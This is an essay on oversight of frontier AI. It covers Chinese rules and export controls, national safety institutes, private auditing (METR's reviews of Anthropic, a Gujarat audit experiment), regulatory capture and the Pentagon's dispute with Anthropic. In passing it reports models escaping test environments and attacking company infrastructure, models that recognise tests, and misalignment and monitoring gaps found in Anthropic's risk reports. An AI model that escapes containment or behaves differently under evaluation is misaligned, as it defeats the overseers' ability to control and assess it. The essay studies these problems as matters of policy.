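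Some companies have since become more open. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article for the state-run Global Times, reports that DeepSeek published a risk policy around the beginning of December, with stricter conditions for releasing its most advanced models. Another developer, MiniMax, disclosed that its M4 model could escape a test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax withheld some abilities from the public version and offered them to a limited set of Chinese research institutions. In both cases, the public relied on the company's own account.

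A statute could turn such choices into duties. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that the legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but that no official draft of a general AI law has appeared. An AI article added to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 provides for better risk monitoring but does not impose detailed duties on companies.

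### Strong powers, little public scrutiny

The Chinese state can act against powerful companies faster than most democracies. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. They also moved quickly in early 2026, when many companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. CNCERT, China's cybersecurity emergency response team, warned that the agent could delete emails and important business data by misinterpreting an instruction, and regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. Officials may also demand more from developers in private than the written rules require.

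Outsiders cannot easily check how well China's regulators oversee AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes the names of approved services but not their test results. Censors restrict what journalists can report, and courts answer to the Communist Party. In California, the Midas Project could publicly accuse OpenAI of breaking its safety policy and ask the attorney general to act. A Chinese group that did the same to a favoured national company would take a much greater risk. If Chinese officials overlook a danger or decide to ignore it, few other people can make them act.

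Published model weights partly make up for this secrecy, because foreign researchers can test many Chinese models without needing permission. In August 2026, for example, news emerged that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around the limits of a test environment at Britain's AISI. But researchers cannot learn about a company's unreleased models or internal incidents from published weights.

The state also wants the industry to grow. Legal scholar Angela Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that the country's AI rules give the public little protection and help the industry by signalling official support and coordinating its development. The government invests in AI companies and buys from them as well as regulating them. The history of the Interim Measures supports her argument. The first draft, in April 2023, would have required developers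 to ensure that their training data was accurate. The final version asked them to take effective measures to improve its accuracy, and added the exemption for unreleased models.

Several people told Asia Society that American limits on chip sales left Chinese developers with less computing power for safety testing. Developers have an interest in making that argument, since they want the limits lifted.

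### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that officials had considered a broader plan that summer, which included restricting open-weight models, limiting funding for start-ups and treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences.

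China's draft export controls would ban exports of some technologies, including those that let AI generate and alter malicious code. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would also ban exports of core technology from models trained on the country's most sensitive data. Other technologies, such as AI tools for finding software flaws, would need an export licence.

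Installing a restricted model abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through a website or app would not, according to the commerce ministry's answers to journalists, reprinted by the financial news site 金融界 in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Open-source releases would get automatic licences almost as soon as a company applied, and technology already public would need none.

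While China's Ministry of Commerce considers comments on the draft, companies must register exports of the listed technologies. They must state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value (商务部, 2026). DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

Registration will give officials more information about where Chinese AI technology goes, but not about how dangerous it is. The draft also makes it easy to release open-weight models, which developers cannot recall. Beijing has reasons to accept that risk. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that open models attract investment and talent to Chinese start-ups and challenge expensive American rivals. Beijing could still treat the most capable models more strictly, and Jamestown Foundation's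 *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports signs that officials are considering it.

### Five countries without a frontier developer

South Korea, Japan, Canada, Singapore and India all have public bodies that study or test AI safety, but none of those bodies can force a developer to hand over a model. The table shows the position in early 2026.

| Country | Law in force | Testing body | Powers | Frontier developer based there |
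|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | AI Safety Institute, within a state research institute | None of its own; the science ministry can inspect companies and order corrections | No |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | AI Safety Institute, within a government IT agency | None of its own; the government can investigate and give advice | No |
| Canada | No general AI law; a bill lapsed in January 2025 | Canadian AI Safety Institute | None | No; Cohere makes models for businesses |
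| Singapore | No general AI law; voluntary guidance | AI Safety Institute, based at a university | None | No |
| India | No general AI law; rules on labelling AI-made media | IndiaAI Safety Institute, a network of research institutions | None | No |

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, imposes legal duties on foreign and domestic companies. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, monitor safety incidents and report the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. If officials suspect a breach, they can inspect a company's records and order it to correct the problem. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. OpenAI's revenue in 2025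 averaged more than that amount every minute, so the ministry's right to information is more useful than its power to punish.

Japan relies mainly on persuasion to oversee AI. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 set up an AI headquarters led by the prime minister, and lets the government investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then advise the company. The law says companies should cooperate but contains no fines, so officials count on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government. In October 2025 they asked OpenAI to stop its Sora 2 video generator from infringing the copyright of Japanese works. OpenAI had already promised copyright owners more control, so it is hard to know how much the request achieved. Japan's approach places little burden on companies and may encourage candour, but officials have no formal remedy if a developer refuses to show them a model.

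### Borrowing influence

Countries without a frontier developer can still set conditions for entering their markets. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. ChatGPT returned to Italy about a month later, after OpenAI had changed its privacy practices. In February 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app for about two months. Both cases concerned personal data. A country could apply the same pressure over safety tests, but it would risk losing a product that its hospitals and businesses use.

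Governments are also customers. Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from official devices in early 2025, citing security risks. A government could go further by buying only models that an independent body has tested. One small country's contracts would matter little to OpenAI, but several countries could agree on the same condition.

The Netherlands and Japan restrict exports of machines used to make the advanced chips that AI developers need, mainly to limit China's access to those chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes using chips to enforce oversight instead. Only countries with approved safety regulation could import the most advanced chips. Inspectors could also send coded challenges to random chips in a data centre, and a chip that failed to respond in time might be working on an undeclared training run. The plan depends on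 frontier models continuing to need enormous numbers of chips in a few places. No group of governments has adopted it, and existing export controls do not depend on whether a buyer accepts safety inspections.

Governments have made more progress on joint testing and pooling expertise. Government institutes formed an international network in November 2024, with ten founding members including Canada, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

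In one early exercise, the institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, using speakers from the participating countries, and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. A British or American institute working alone could easily have missed this. The exercise also gave small institutes methods they could reuse. But the network gives its members no right to see unreleased models, and it had no power to restore Britain's access when the US government interrupted it in September 2026. Qiao and colleagues also identify cross-border exchange of risk information and joint emergency exercises as particularly weak areas.

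Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Uuk reports that the three policy groups that wrote to EU leaders in November 2026 also asked them to support it. The name echoes the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 and which Canada's Mark Carney chaired before he became prime minister. That board brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, but its recommendations are not legally binding. A similar board for AI could warn members about dangers and help them agree on standards, while leaving enforcement to each government. It would need American cooperation to get information about much of frontier AI development. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" centralised international control of AI, according to AI Safety in China.

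China offers developing countries another source of help. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of its World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. China's commerce ministry has promised to make it easier to export technology to members for training and shared projects. This could build expertise in countries that have little, but the government teaching them also wants them to adopt Chinese models.

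### What the American and Chinese governments agreed

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a communication channel for incidents. Lee notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that neither side agreed to slow development. Beijing had already rejected a proposal to do so from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. An analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

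The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. The two countries had already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

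The incident channel could add most to either country's oversight capacity. If an agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked American computers, Beijing could tell Washington what the agent was and how to stop it. This might also keep officials from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack. But a government can share only what it knows. No federal law requires American developers to report a loss of control, and China depends heavily on its developers to recognise and report what happens in their own systems.

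## Can private auditors do the government's work?

Private auditors could supply staff that public agencies lack. The six signatories of the White House Accord each have until 31 December 2026 to hire an auditor, and the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to use licensed auditors. Proposals for private auditing differ mainly in who picks the auditor, who pays, who sees the result and who acts on it.

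### Four ways to arrange an audit

In the simplest arrangement, the developer hires its own auditor. Under OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, large developers would hire an independent auditor once a year. In a commentary on the blueprint, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology points out that this auditor would check whether a company follows its own safety framework, but not whether its public report is complete or its redactions are justified. A company could therefore pass while leaving its worst results out of the report.

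Under accreditation, a public body decides who is qualified to audit, but the developer still chooses and pays one of the approved firms. Audits of American public companies have worked this way since 2002, when Congress responded to Enron's collapse by creating a board that can investigate and fine auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted to force companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

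A public body could also assign the auditor and pay it from a common fund. The developer then has no say in who examines it and cannot reward a lenient report with another contract.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed giving private companies much more of the state's work in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government would set the outcomes it wants and license several private regulators, which would compete to sell their services to developers. For example, the government might limit how often criminals use a model for fraud. One private regulator might require identity checks, and another might scan conversations with its own AI. Each developer would buy the service it preferred. The government would measure the fraud and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients exceeded the limit.

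Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* builds on this idea. It proposes a voluntary scheme in which developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

| Arrangement | Who picks | Who pays | Who sees the full result | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, unless a law requires more | Developer |
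| Accredited auditor | Developer, from an approved list | Developer | Developer, and a regulator if the law requires it | Regulator, if there is one; the accrediting body can strike off a bad auditor |
| Assigned auditor | Public body | Developers, through a common fund | Developer and public body | Regulator, if there is one; the public body can stop giving work to a bad auditor |
| Licensed private regulator | Developer, from licensed competitors | Developer | Private regulator, which the government supervises | Private regulator; the government can withdraw its licence |

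### Why use private auditors at all?

Private organisations can move quickly. Anthropic committed in September 2026 to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and it announced on 15 October that a team had started. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, took more than nine months to fill one senior scientific post. An auditing firm can also set its own salaries, hire people of any nationality and apply what it learns at one developer to the next. Engineers may speak more freely to an auditor than to an official who can fine their employer.

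The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) adds a political reason for having private auditors do the technical work and a federal body oversee them. Recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for American agencies to act independently of the president, so the federation expects neutral technical oversight by agencies to erode.

But there are few qualified auditors. METR, the best-known evaluator of frontier models, has about 35 employees (SE Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026), while Anthropic has thousands. Khan notes that no certified assessors exist yet, and that there is no agreed way to measure some of the most serious dangers, such as loss of control. Licensing can determine which firms developers may hire, but it cannot produce experts or methods for measuring these dangers.

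### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best available test of private auditing in frontier AI. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. The company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in one of its automated filters for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists.

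In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the new rating on METR's behalf. They worked only from the internal version of the report, without inspecting Anthropic's systems, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

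METR's best guess was that the risk was low. But it called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that the methods used would reveal a higher risk if there were one. It agreed with the rating mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. To cause a catastrophe on its own initiative, a model would need harmful aims, the ability to carry them out and a way past the company's safeguards. If it lacks the ability, the risk is low even when nobody can be sure about its aims or the safeguards, but this reassurance weakens as models become more capable.

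METR judged the company's monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested. It based this judgment on examples that appeared only in the internal report, so even an expert could not have reached the same conclusion from the public version. This is the strongest evidence so far that an auditor with confidential access can correct the public record. The public learned that the monitoring had problems but could not examine the examples.

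METR had doubted Anthropic's reasoning before. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found several supporting claims weak. It would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. An auditor examining a model before release does not have that evidence. In May, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research.

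The terms of METR's work changed considerably during the autumn.

| METR's publication in 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September, on Mythos 5.1's research abilities | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and 10 business days of access to the model | Could review and edit it |
| 20 October, on misalignment | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact it |
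| 5 November, on automated research | A private version of the risk report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information |

METR did the September work without payment (METR, 2026). Under the arrangement announced on 15 October, six METR evaluators have access comparable to an employee's and can publish their conclusions without a company veto (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*).

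Even after the veto was removed, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared without most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic redacted it, saying it wanted to keep back information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms. This is much better than silent editing, but readers have to trust METR's judgement.

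On the same day, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning of danger from automated research. Nobody in the US government had the job of settling that disagreement or deciding what Anthropic should do about it.

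### How independent is METR?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it. METR refuses cash from AI companies, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But it accepts free use of their models, and SE Gyges argues this access is worth a great deal of money. He also traces part of METR's funding to a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

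These ties have not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic repeatedly. SE Gyges's stronger argument is that Anthropic can end the arrangement. An AI company can withdraw a voluntary evaluator's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors. METR's reputation would make this embarrassing for Anthropic, but an unknown firm competing for the same work might find it safer to be agreeable.

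Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic, so a harsh assessment could damage a business relationship worth more than the assessment. Auditors have long faced this problem. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other services.

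### An experiment with pollution auditors

A field experiment in Gujarat, India, tested what happens when a company can no longer choose and pay its auditor. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured the factories' emissions three times a year and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off dishonest ones, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

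Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the audit system still produced unreliable reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors had evidently not taken all the measurements. An auditor known to be lenient could also expect more business.

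The researchers worked with the regulator and studied 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly put about half of the factories under new rules and left the others under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random
- auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so the factory could not reward or punish them
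- engineers from independent colleges returned, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks
- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000

Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory met the pollution standard. Many of the invented figures fell just below the legal limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

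The factories also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with factories under the old rules, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator set penalties. It reserved the harshest, which could include closure or disconnection from electricity, for factories far above the limit, so accurate reports put the worst polluters at greater risk of severe punishment.

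Every factory in the reformed group got all four changes, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The researchers think the changes supported one another. For example, auditors who were paid more but not re-checked could still take bribes, and auditors who were re-checked but not randomly assigned would still have a reason to please their next client.

### What carries over to AI

The result casts doubt on AI laws that rely on accreditation alone. Gujarat already certified its auditors, required factories to rotate them and threatened to decertify those who cheated, but factories could still choose an auditor who would give them a good report. A law that licenses AI auditors and lets developers pick among them would leave the same incentive in place. Duflo and colleagues cite research that found a similar pattern in credit ratings. It compared an agency paid by the companies it rated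 with one paid by investors, and their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

The re-checks are harder to transfer to AI. Two engineers who sample water from the same pipe should get similar results, so a large difference suggests that one of them made a mistake or lied. But AI evaluators can honestly disagree because they used different tests or because one gave the model more time than the other. An official could still re-check parts of the work that have a definite answer, such as whether an auditor ran the tests it described on the correct version of the model, or whether it read all the incident logs.

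Re-checking a sample of audits also deters less when there are few audits. In Gujarat, where engineers repeated a fifth of the visits, an auditor who invented the results of ten visits had about a 90% chance of having at least one repeated (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). If five AI developers each had one audit a year and officials re-examined one of the five, an auditor with a single client would have an 80% chance of avoiding re-examination. Officials should instead check a random fifth of the claims in every audit.

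Random assignment requires enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and an auditor needed about a day for each factory visit. An AI evaluator may need months to understand a developer's systems, and replacing the team every year would lose that knowledge. A public body could assign a team for several years and bar its members from working for the developer afterwards.

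Factories in Gujarat knew when the auditors were coming and could run their filters harder that day. Models that recognise tests create a similar problem for AI evaluators, even if the developer hasn't tried to cheat. Records of how staff used the model when nobody was testing it can give evaluators some protection, which is a good reason to place evaluators inside the company.

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. The largest difference from American AI is that a regulator in Gujarat received the audit reports and could close factories, which is why the factories cleaned up. If an AI developer's auditor reports only to the developer's board, as the Accord allows, a more honest audit may not change what the developer does.

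### A clearinghouse for audits

The Federation of American Scientists' proposal would bring several of Gujarat's reforms to AI. Congress would create an Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse to oversee auditing firms, accredit them against minimum standards, pay them from industry fees and assign them to developers. Stable funding would also help new auditing firms enter a market that now has very few.

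The plan's main weakness is that developers would pay the fees voluntarily. A company with weak safeguards has the most reason to stay out, so the clearinghouse might mostly examine companies that would have accepted scrutiny anyway. Lawmakers could make membership compulsory, or governments could refuse to buy models from companies that had not joined.

The clearinghouse could also come under the political pressure it is meant to avoid. A president who can influence other federal bodies may be able to influence the one that assigns auditors. The design limits the damage somewhat, because a politician would have to influence both the clearinghouse and the scientists at a private firm to change a finding. Congress could limit it further by requiring the clearinghouse to assign auditors by lottery and publish the results.

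### When developers choose their regulator

Regulatory markets depend even more on the government's ability to measure outcomes. In Hadfield and Clark's plan, private regulators would compete on price and convenience, but not on how well they protect the public, because the government would require the same outcomes from all of them. If the government could not measure those outcomes, a private regulator could win customers by being lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did.

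Governments could perhaps judge a private regulator by how often its clients' systems are involved in fraud or stolen accounts, because these harms are common. Catastrophes are too rare for this, since a bad regulator may have a perfect record until its clients cause the first one. Near misses, such as agents that escape from a test environment, would be a more useful measure. But officials would need reliable reports of them, and a developer might move to a regulator that defined a near miss more narrowly.

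A government might also find it hard to withdraw a private regulator's licence. If one of only three regulators supervised two leading developers, closing it would leave both unsupervised. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that their model will not work in all circumstances. It is a poor fit for frontier AI while there are so few developers and evaluators, though it could suit the much larger number of companies that build products on frontier models.

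### What happened at Boeing

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a regulator relies on others to do its technical work. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. In 2009, Boeing joined a system under which it managed these employees itself. An FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw the roughly 1,500 people at Boeing who did this work.

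During development, Boeing raised the most MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that some FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers did not. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing had tested it properly. The panel also urged the agency to check whether it had enough experienced engineers.

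Boeing had evidence of the danger from a 2012 simulator test, in which one of its pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly. He described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had not shared this result with the FAA, and it condemned the agency's "grossly insufficient oversight". The committee also obtained a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work, in which 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

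Congress kept the system, but a December 2020 law gave the FAA the power to approve the individual employees who do the agency's work and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. The FAA could hardly have managed without the industry's engineers, and commercial flying had become extremely safe while the agency relied on them.

An outside AI auditor would be more independent than an engineer on Boeing's payroll, but the FAA's mistake could happen under any of the four arrangements. If a developer gives a model new powers and the auditor misses the change, an agency without its own specialists will not know to ask about it, and it cannot tell a careful audit from a superficial one.

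The government therefore needs some technical staff even if private firms do most of the testing. Khan questions whether it should build an auditing industry, since there are only about five frontier developers and the government might assess them faster and more independently itself. That would take far more than the $10 million a year that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre receives, and the government would have to compete with METR and the developers for specialists. It would need to hire fewer of them if it used auditors. A permanent team of perhaps a few dozen could repeat a sample of the auditors' tests, read the unredacted reports and question both the auditor and the developer when the results differed.

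## What are the dangers of government oversight?

Expert staff make an agency more competent, but it can still favour the companies it oversees, punish a critic, hide what it knows or take too long to decide. Agencies in other fields have done all four, and some of the best evidence of these dangers comes from the US government's dealings with AI developers in 2026.

### How companies capture a regulator

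Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions come to serve the interests of those it regulates, and it can happen without bribery. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that companies have more money than the general public and a stronger interest in each rule. Suppose a rule would cost each of five developers $100 million a year and save each of 130 million American households $10. Households would gain $1.3 billion in total, and developers would lose $500 million. But each developer could sensibly spend millions fighting the rule, while few people would write a letter to save $10.

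According to the same article, AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources. An agency may depend on developers for information about their models and hire many of its staff from them. Developers may also influence which problems the agency thinks deserve attention, and this influence is the hardest to see. Leach (2026) studied a series of US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. This is good evidence of who had the senators' attention, but not of what they would have done after hearing from other people.

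Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen named agenda-setting as a way the industry influences American AI policy, 13 named advocacy, 10 influence over academics and nine control of information. The experts mostly feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation or none. The interviews collected the opinions of a small group and did not measure the industry's influence.

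David Sacks worries about strict rules that protect large developers from competition. He accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy" in October 2025, and a year later used the same term for Dario Amodei's outline of a federal law. A company's support for a rule does not prove regulatory capture, since a rule can benefit both the company and the public. Who would bear the burden is a more useful test, and Amodei's outline would mainly burden Anthropic and its largest rivals.

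Other clauses in the developers' proposals deserve more suspicion. Anthropic's bill would have left evaluators unlicensed, and OpenAI's blueprint would let a company release a model if government testers missed their deadline. Such clauses weaken the overseer, which is the kind of capture that most worried Wei's experts. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* observes that large technology firms have often exploited existing regulation instead of seeking new barriers against competitors.

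Keeping AI regulators small, as some critics recommend, would make them easier for industry to capture. Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the federal agency responsible for offshore drilling had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, and it took many of its technical standards from the oil industry's main lobbying organisation. An AI agency without its own testers would depend on developers in the same way. Creating no regulator at all, which these critics also suggest, would give developers the freedom they might otherwise have gained through capture.

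### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also use its power against a company that displeases it. The fullest account of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

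That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security and excluding it from sensitive military systems. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

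Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, even on unrelated work. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. He based the designation on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, which called the company hostile. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

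Anthropic sued in two courts because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the laws to the federal appeals court in Washington. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the appeals court's reasoning.

| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply-chain risk under the law | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product; no bad motive needed |
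| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was Anthropic entitled to respond first? | Yes | No; a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Struck down one designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Upheld the other designation by 2 votes to 1 |

Both rulings can stand because the definitions differ, but the courts also disagreed about the government's motive. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin noted that Anthropic's restrictions had applied for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance. Nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until the argument became public. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

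The appeals court majority in Washington thought that Anthropic's good intentions did not matter, because the company shapes how each new version of Claude behaves. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the judges took seriously the possibility that a model could shut down during a military operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions.

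On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as open in November. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

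Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, that a supplier who reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty during operations. Voters also elected Trump, not Amodei, to command the armed forces. These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another company, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but they do not justify ordering contractors to stop using Claude for non-military work.

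### When the overseer is also a customer

The government used its powers as a buyer, not an AI safety law, against Anthropic. But if the same government collects reports about dangerous models, a developer may fear that an honest report will count against it in its next contract negotiation. Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic, is also responsible for setting up the AI task force's incident reporting. There is no evidence that he has misused a report, but Anthropic has reason to be wary of telling him about its failures.

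The lack of an AI regulator did not protect Anthropic in the dispute. Within four months the government had banned the company's products, threatened it with a defence-production law and used export controls to force two of its models offline. Opponents of regulation could cite this as proof that officials should not get any more power over AI. But a law with published standards and a right of appeal could make such treatment of a company harder, provided that officials could not bypass it with their other powers.

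Congress could also separate the two roles. In 1974 it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave its regulatory work to a new agency. Congress could similarly have a civilian agency receive AI incident reports and forbid it to share them with officials who negotiate contracts.

### Secrecy and concentrated power

Security agencies know things about weapons and hacking that civilian testers do not, but they usually work in secret. From 2006 to 2013, the National Security Agency collected the phone records of millions of Americans under orders from a secret court. Judges and some members of Congress knew about the programme and let it continue. The public learned of it only when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked one of the orders. A federal privacy board then found no counterterrorism investigation in which the programme had made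 a concrete difference to the outcome, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it.

AI oversight could develop the same problem. The government's main AI testers no longer publish their results, and Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would give the NSA the weights of unreleased frontier models. The NSA could use them to look for dangerous hacking abilities, but it also breaks into foreign networks. If a model found a flaw in widely used software, the agency might choose to exploit it without telling the software's maker. According to news reports that Lin cited, the NSA had begun to deploy Anthropic's Mythos by April 2026.

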